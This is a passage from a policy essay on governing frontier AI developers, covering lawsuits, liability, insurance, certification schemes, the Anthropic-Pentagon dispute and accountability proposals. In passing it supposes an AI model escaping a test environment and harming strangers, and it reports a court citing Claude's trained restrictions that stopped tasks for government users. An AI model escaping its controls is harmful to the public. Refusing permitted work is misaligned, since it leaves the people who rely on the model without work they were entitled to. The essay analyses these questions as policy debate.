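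State attorneys general do not face this difficulty, because they can sue on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. On 28 September it asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Granting that request would give a judge one of a regulator's jobs. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The October suits mainly concern harm to individual users, so they may improve ChatGPT's treatment of teenagers more than the security of OpenAI's test environments.

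Duball observed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI, although the agency was already investigating. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The Joint Commitment gives outsiders no right to such documents, but a company that ignores a subpoena can end up in court. However, the FTC has to look for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company can be honest with its customers about a model that is dangerous to everyone else.

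### Why damages are a weak defence against rare catastrophes

Lawyers largely agree that a developer should pay if its model escapes from a test and harms strangers. Liability is harder to assign when a customer misuses the model. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. The province will have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to warn and that a warning would have changed what happened.

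Proving causation could be harder still after a biological attack. The attacker might have used a model, a textbook and advice from a friend, and the logs showing what the model contributed might have been deleted. California's ban on blaming the AI does not help here, because developers can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries about the opposite outcome. Courts normally limit liability to harm that a company could reasonably foresee. Ball argues that because people need intelligence for nearly everything they do, it is hard to say which misuses of an intelligent machine its maker could not foresee. Telephone companies are not liable for fraud committed by phone, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection. He also expects lawyers to sue whichever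 company has the most money, so if a small firm carelessly built an agent on Anthropic's model, they would be more likely to sue Anthropic.

Disclaimers weaken customers' claims. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous year, whichever is more. Such a clause may fail in court if somebody is physically injured, and it does not bind people who never agreed to it. But courts in many states refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of shops might lose sales and have no claim.

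Even a successful claim cannot recover more than the company has, and Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, writes in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that companies can reduce the amount available to victims. He points out that shareholders often collect years of profits before the harm becomes clear and never have to return them, and that large groups put risky work in subsidiaries with few assets. He would let victims pursue the subsidiary's owners, one level after another, until they reached one able to pay.

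The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for near misses while they can still pay. Suppose an escaped AI model does $10 million of damage, and a court finds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same failure would have caused a $500 billion disaster. The court could add 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million, in punitive damages. This would give the company a strong reason to prevent another escape. But nobody knows how to estimate that chance reliably, and the punitive damages in this example would be 50 times the actual harm, while the US Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times.

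Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. Ball notes that most end in dismissal or settlement, which leaves few rulings to guide other companies. Ball also notes that victims receive only about half of the money defendants pay. An American fund for people injured by vaccines passes on about 85 per cent. By the time a court decides whether a model was safe enough, many developers will have released several more.

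### What insurers cover and exclude

An insurer bases its premium on the expected loss. If it thinks a developer will cause a $300 million claim once in a hundred years, it needs to charge $3 million a year, plus its costs and a margin. It can estimate the odds of a factory fire from long records. It can also send an engineer to inspect the building, charge less if there are sprinklers and refuse cover if there are none. An insurer can therefore do some of a regulator's work, but only for risks that it understands and is willing to cover.

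AI is difficult to insure partly because one flaw can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer will pay an average of $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $200 million in a year. If every business uses the same model and they all fail together, it will usually pay nothing, but about once in a hundred years it will owe $10 billion.

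Many insurers have responded by limiting their exposure. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, has offered insurers clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist insurers, by contrast, sell policies for losses such as an AI agent's costly mistakes, often after testing the product. These policies typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though some of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 0.1 per cent of the losses from a $500 billion disaster.

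Insurers have good reason to inspect a customer-service agent that might promise the wrong refund, but little reason to check whether a frontier model could help somebody make a weapon, because their policies would cover so little of the loss. US law requires nuclear reactor owners to carry liability insurance but has no such requirement for AI developers.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

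Ball proposes using protection from lawsuits to draw developers into private regulation. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one and submit to a yearly audit. If it passed, nobody could sue it for injuries or losses caused by customers who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would also remain liable for its own use of its models, so certification would not have shielded OpenAI from claims over Hugging Face.

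The plan has advantages over the Joint Commitment. Developers would gain something valuable by joining, and a public body would decide who was qualified to audit them. Competing certifiers could try different methods and update their standards faster than a legislature. Ball also proposes that they certify whole companies, including their internal models and security. He points out that legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training did not cover some advanced "reasoning" models.

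However, developers would choose their certifiers, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Ball anticipates that they might choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, he would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would immediately end the protection of every company it had certified. A careful developer would thus have a reason to avoid a certifier with reckless clients.

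Whether that is enough depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose the protection is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, and a lenient certifier saves it $100 million a year in safety work. If the developer would lose one year's protection on revocation, the lenient certifier is still the more profitable choice unless the yearly chance of revocation exceeds 10 per cent. The chance would be far lower than that if the commission waited for a major disaster before acting. The commission might also hesitate to punish a certifier used by most of the leading developers, since that would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Unannounced checks on certifiers' work, as in Gujarat, would make revocation more likely before anyone was hurt.

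The broad version of the protection also removes the incentive discussed earlier in the cases where it is most needed. If a customer used a certified model to cause a $500 billion disaster, the developer would owe the victims nothing unless they could prove something like gross negligence. Ball accepts that legislators could limit the protection to smaller incidents, for example those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, a certified developer might get only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. This seems a better bargain, though fewer developers might join.

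Legislators have considered similar exchanges. An early version of the 2025 California bill to license private certifiers would have given certified developers an advantage in injury lawsuits, but the bill did not pass. The same year, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some claims if they published technical details of their models. Her bill would not have required anyone to check that the models were safe.

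Strine, by contrast, thinks companies that harm others with AI should at first face strict liability, however careful they were, because victims cannot be expected to prove that an algorithm behaved unreasonably. He thinks a company's ignorance of how its AI works should count against it. Once there are reliable ways to demonstrate safety, companies could defend themselves by showing that they had used them. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their race with China, while Strine thinks such races make firm rules necessary. He compares an unregulated market to a badly refereed football match, in which even the clean players start fouling to keep up.

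Both sides would make a developer pay when its own model escapes. They differ mainly over who should bear the cost of other harms while nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. Under Ball's plan, victims of misuse would bear much of it. Strict liability would put it on companies, which can do something to reduce the risk, but the largest losses would still exceed what they could pay.

Strine therefore wants public regulation as well as lawsuits, and he worries that companies will spend money to prevent it. He would require shareholders to approve a company's political spending by a large majority. Some political spending by AI companies supports regulation. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favors regulating AI. But if companies restrain themselves partly because they fear a new law, any company that can pay to make the law less likely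 has less reason for restraint.

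## Who decides the acceptable risk, and to whom companies answer

Where no law limits the risk from an AI model, the developer's own leaders decide how much danger other people must live with. They may decide wisely, but somebody should be able to make them explain the decision and to act if the explanation is poor.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an audit office that exposes waste in a ministry usually cannot force a change, but parliament can.

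On this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular may have the job of examining it. Consulting people before a decision does not count either, because it does not oblige anyone to justify the result afterwards. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. Anthropic showed the virtue when it rewrote its safety framework and published its reasons, but no outside body had the power to reject them.

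| Who might hold an AI developer to account | Power to question | Power to impose consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Can demand answers, mostly from managers | Can dismiss the chief executive or refuse a release |
| Investors | Can ask at shareholder meetings, or sue with a large enough stake | Can sell, but have few votes at Anthropic or SpaceX |
| Customers | Large ones can ask before signing a contract | Can buy from a competitor |
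| Staff | Can ask internally, at some risk to their jobs | Can resign, or go to the press or the authorities |
| Government | Can issue subpoenas, and demand reports under some state and European laws | Can sue, fine or cancel contracts, and in the EU can order a model off the market |
| People exposed to the risk | Have no general right to an answer | Can sue once harmed, or vote for a new law if they live in the right country |

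The people with the most to lose are the least able to hold a developer to account. An AI-assisted attack on a payment network could ruin a shopkeeper in Nairobi who has no shares in the developer, no contract with it and no vote in the United States. Most of the other groups in the table care about things besides safety. Investors may punish a company for missing a launch, and customers may leave if a model refuses too many requests, so a board that answered fully to both groups could still be reckless.

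### Measuring a risk and deciding who bears it

Suppose engineers find that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. It would also speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year. The disaster risk would average out to 100 deaths a year, a tenth of the number of lives saved.

Even if those figures are right, the engineers have not shown that the company is entitled to release the model. The people who would die in the disaster may not be the ones whom the new medicines would save, and many people would refuse an avoidable chance of a million deaths at once, however many lives the release would save on average. Better testing might change the estimate to 1 in 20,000, but it could not settle whether strangers have to accept that risk.

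Public regulators decide openly how much risk is acceptable. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. Engineers can calculate whether a plant meets that limit, but the limit is a judgement about what neighbours should have to tolerate. The commission asked for public comments before adopting it.

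In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe two gaps. Governments lack technical knowledge that the companies hold, which is a reason to involve private experts. But when companies decide which risks to accept, they choose values for everyone else, and Hadfield and Freedman think only a government can close that democratic gap.

In practice the two questions overlap. Engineers make value judgements when they choose which harms to test for or how cautious to be with thin evidence. The evidence on frontier models is nearly always thin, so these judgements matter more than they would for a reactor. A developer could at least list these judgements in its safety case so that others can dispute them.

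### Careful companies and slow governments

Defenders of private governance can reasonably reply that an elected government may not understand the technology, or may understand it and do nothing. No US law required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company that waited for Congress before acting on its own test results would have protected nobody. The public seems to want more from its government, since nearly 70 per cent of US adults in a Quinnipiac survey that Hadfield and Freedman cite said it was not doing enough to regulate AI.

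This reply justifies restraint better than it justifies a release. A company hardly needs the public's permission to impose less risk than the law allows, but it needs a much better reason to impose more. Being more careful than its competitors is not obviously such a reason, since even the least careful company may believe it is more careful than the rest. Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can also weaken political support for binding rules, in which case the temporary arrangement could last a long time.

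Many people inside AI companies do not want to rely on the companies to restrain themselves. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A company's restraint can also burden others, or at least a customer may say that it does, as the US military has.

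### Anthropic's limits on military use

The negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon are unusually well documented because both sides' emails became evidence in court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed account of them.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

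On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

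After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so two courts heard the case. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the contractual limits by technical means. She also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation and told the company "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting it of sabotage.

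A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The majority gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude itself, which had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. (Lin had discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and attributed it to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model.)

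The judges in Washington also disagreed about the word "manipulate". The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that somebody will manipulate how a product works. Anthropic said this meant hostile acts, but the majority held that motive was irrelevant. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, describes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, and objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

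If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts but cannot bar its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. But the rulings may not stand. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

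Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so neither ruling entitles a company to keep both its limits and its contract. Private restrictions on a government customer therefore last only while the government tolerates them. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. The dispute may also make companies warier of confiding in the government. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the designation, is now building the system through which AI developers are supposed to report their problems early.

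### Who should have set the limits?

Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". In remarks quoted by Lawfare, a legal affairs site, he said that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". The America First Policy Institute sided with the government. Writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on practical grounds that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier reserves control over the lawful use of something they depend on.

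The democratic argument has force because voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not Amodei. But Amodei accepted in a March statement that operational decisions belong to the military, and said that the two exceptions concerned broad categories of use. A supplier may also decline to sell for a purpose it considers wrong. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers, so it is hard to call Anthropic's refusal a veto.

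Michael's argument also depends on Congress having decided the matter. Where Congress has passed no law on a new use of AI, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the Pentagon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, criticised both sides for setting such rules by haggling. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, noted that by the end of February lawmakers had contributed little beyond a letter from four senators urging the two sides to keep talking. Members of Congress have since proposed safeguards for military AI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

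Until a law passes, the rules remain in contracts, an arrangement that another Lawfare article calls "regulation by contract". The parties can change a contract without anyone else's approval. After a public backlash, OpenAI used social media to announce amendments to key terms of its Pentagon deal. The new terms may have been better, but no legislature wrote either version.

### What the companies ask for

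Most of the large developers now say they want some form of public regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit news site Tech Policy Press, compares the main policy statements of five companies.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Who would check the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency, if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random |
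| OpenAI | Does not say, but wants a stronger federal testing centre | Independent auditors, whom every state law should require |
| Google | No agency with a general power to block, but developers would certify models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Established audit firms, once a year |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | A new regulator that licenses models | Outside testers, as part of licensing |
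| Meta | Nobody, but the government would see partly trained models | Does not mention outside audits |

Anthropic and Microsoft would let a public body decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Under Google's plan, auditors would at first check whether a company had followed its own stated process, so the company would still choose its limits, as it does under the Joint Commitment. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month".

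These are negotiating positions as well as opinions. A licence that costs a large developer little could keep a small competitor out of the market, and a company can endorse the idea of a regulator while opposing every bill that would create one. A stronger test of companies' support will come when a bill is close to passing. That may be soon, because Democrats will control the next Congress and companies are already presenting it with proposals.

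The Pentagon dispute also exposes a danger in Anthropic's plan. An agency that can block an unsafe model could block a safe one because its maker had annoyed the president. The agency would need to publish its criteria and give written reasons for each decision, and developers would need a quick way to appeal to a court.

Hadfield and Freedman suggest instead that the government define the outcomes AI systems must achieve, such as a maximum level of biological risk, and license competing private bodies to verify them. Ball's plan for private certification would let each certifier write its own safety standards, whereas here elected officials would set the limit and private experts would work out how to test for it. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this model. The model depends on officials being able to state a measurable limit, which nobody has yet managed for the worst risks of frontier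 AI.

### Principles from Dumfries House

People outside government and industry also write rules. In autumn 2026 King Charles III invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts discussions on British-American relations, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which took two months to negotiate. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, December 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. They pledge to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of it.

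The principles may do some good, because the king can bring rival executives together without seeming to favour one of them, and legislators sometimes turn voluntary norms into law. But LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Neither the king nor the foundation can demand an explanation from a company that ignores the principles, so they lack most of what Bovens requires. The word "safe" also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, which is the decision that the people exposed to the risk would most want to influence.

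### Votes for staff, seats for the public and published audits

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes adding a second chamber, representing workers, alongside the shareholders' board. Each chamber could veto major strategic decisions, and together they would choose the top managers. This would give employees more power than the German system, in which workers elect half of a large company's supervisory board but the shareholders' side picks the chair, who breaks ties.

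Ferreras mainly argues that AI changes too quickly for outsiders to follow, while the people building it see each decision as it is made. An elected chamber would have helped the two OpenAI employees whose emails about monitoring had no effect, because its members could have questioned executives and backed their questions with the threat of a veto.

A workers' chamber with a veto would do less to settle how much risk the public should bear. Employees of AI developers often own valuable shares in the company and believe in its product. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board, and a workers' chamber would probably have done the same. Workers could also use a veto to block a costly safety measure as easily as a dangerous launch. Employees know far more than the public about the danger, but they are not representative of the people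 exposed to it.

Public representatives on the board would address that problem directly, but the United States has a discouraging precedent. From 1864 the President appointed five directors of the Union Pacific railway, who did not stop insiders from overcharging the company to build its line, in what became the Crédit Mobilier scandal. The government appointees that McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose for AI developers' boards would also be in a minority, and a duty of confidentiality could stop them from telling the public what they learned.

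A panel of ordinary people, chosen by lot like a jury, might be better suited to deciding the acceptable risk. Its members would not need to run a company. They could hear the engineers' estimate, question critics and say how much danger they would accept for which benefits. The panel could include people from other countries, who have no vote in American elections. If the company could ignore the panel's answer, though, the panel would be advising the company rather than holding it to account. The panel would have more influence if a regulator had to respond to its advice in writing before setting a limit.

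Publishing audit findings would be quicker to arrange, since the six signatories of the Joint Commitment could agree to it before their first audits begin. They could reasonably object that a report might show attackers where a company is weak, and that staff may speak less freely if their words will become public. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its ratings confidential partly so that staff will speak freely, but the NRC also inspects nuclear plants and publishes its findings, and AI developers have no equivalent second inspector.

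A company could meet both objections by publishing only what the auditor examined, how serious each problem was and whether the company had fixed it. Somebody would still need to act on the findings. A state attorney general could compare them with the company's advertising, and a congressional committee could ask the company's chief executive why it started selling a model before fixing a serious problem.
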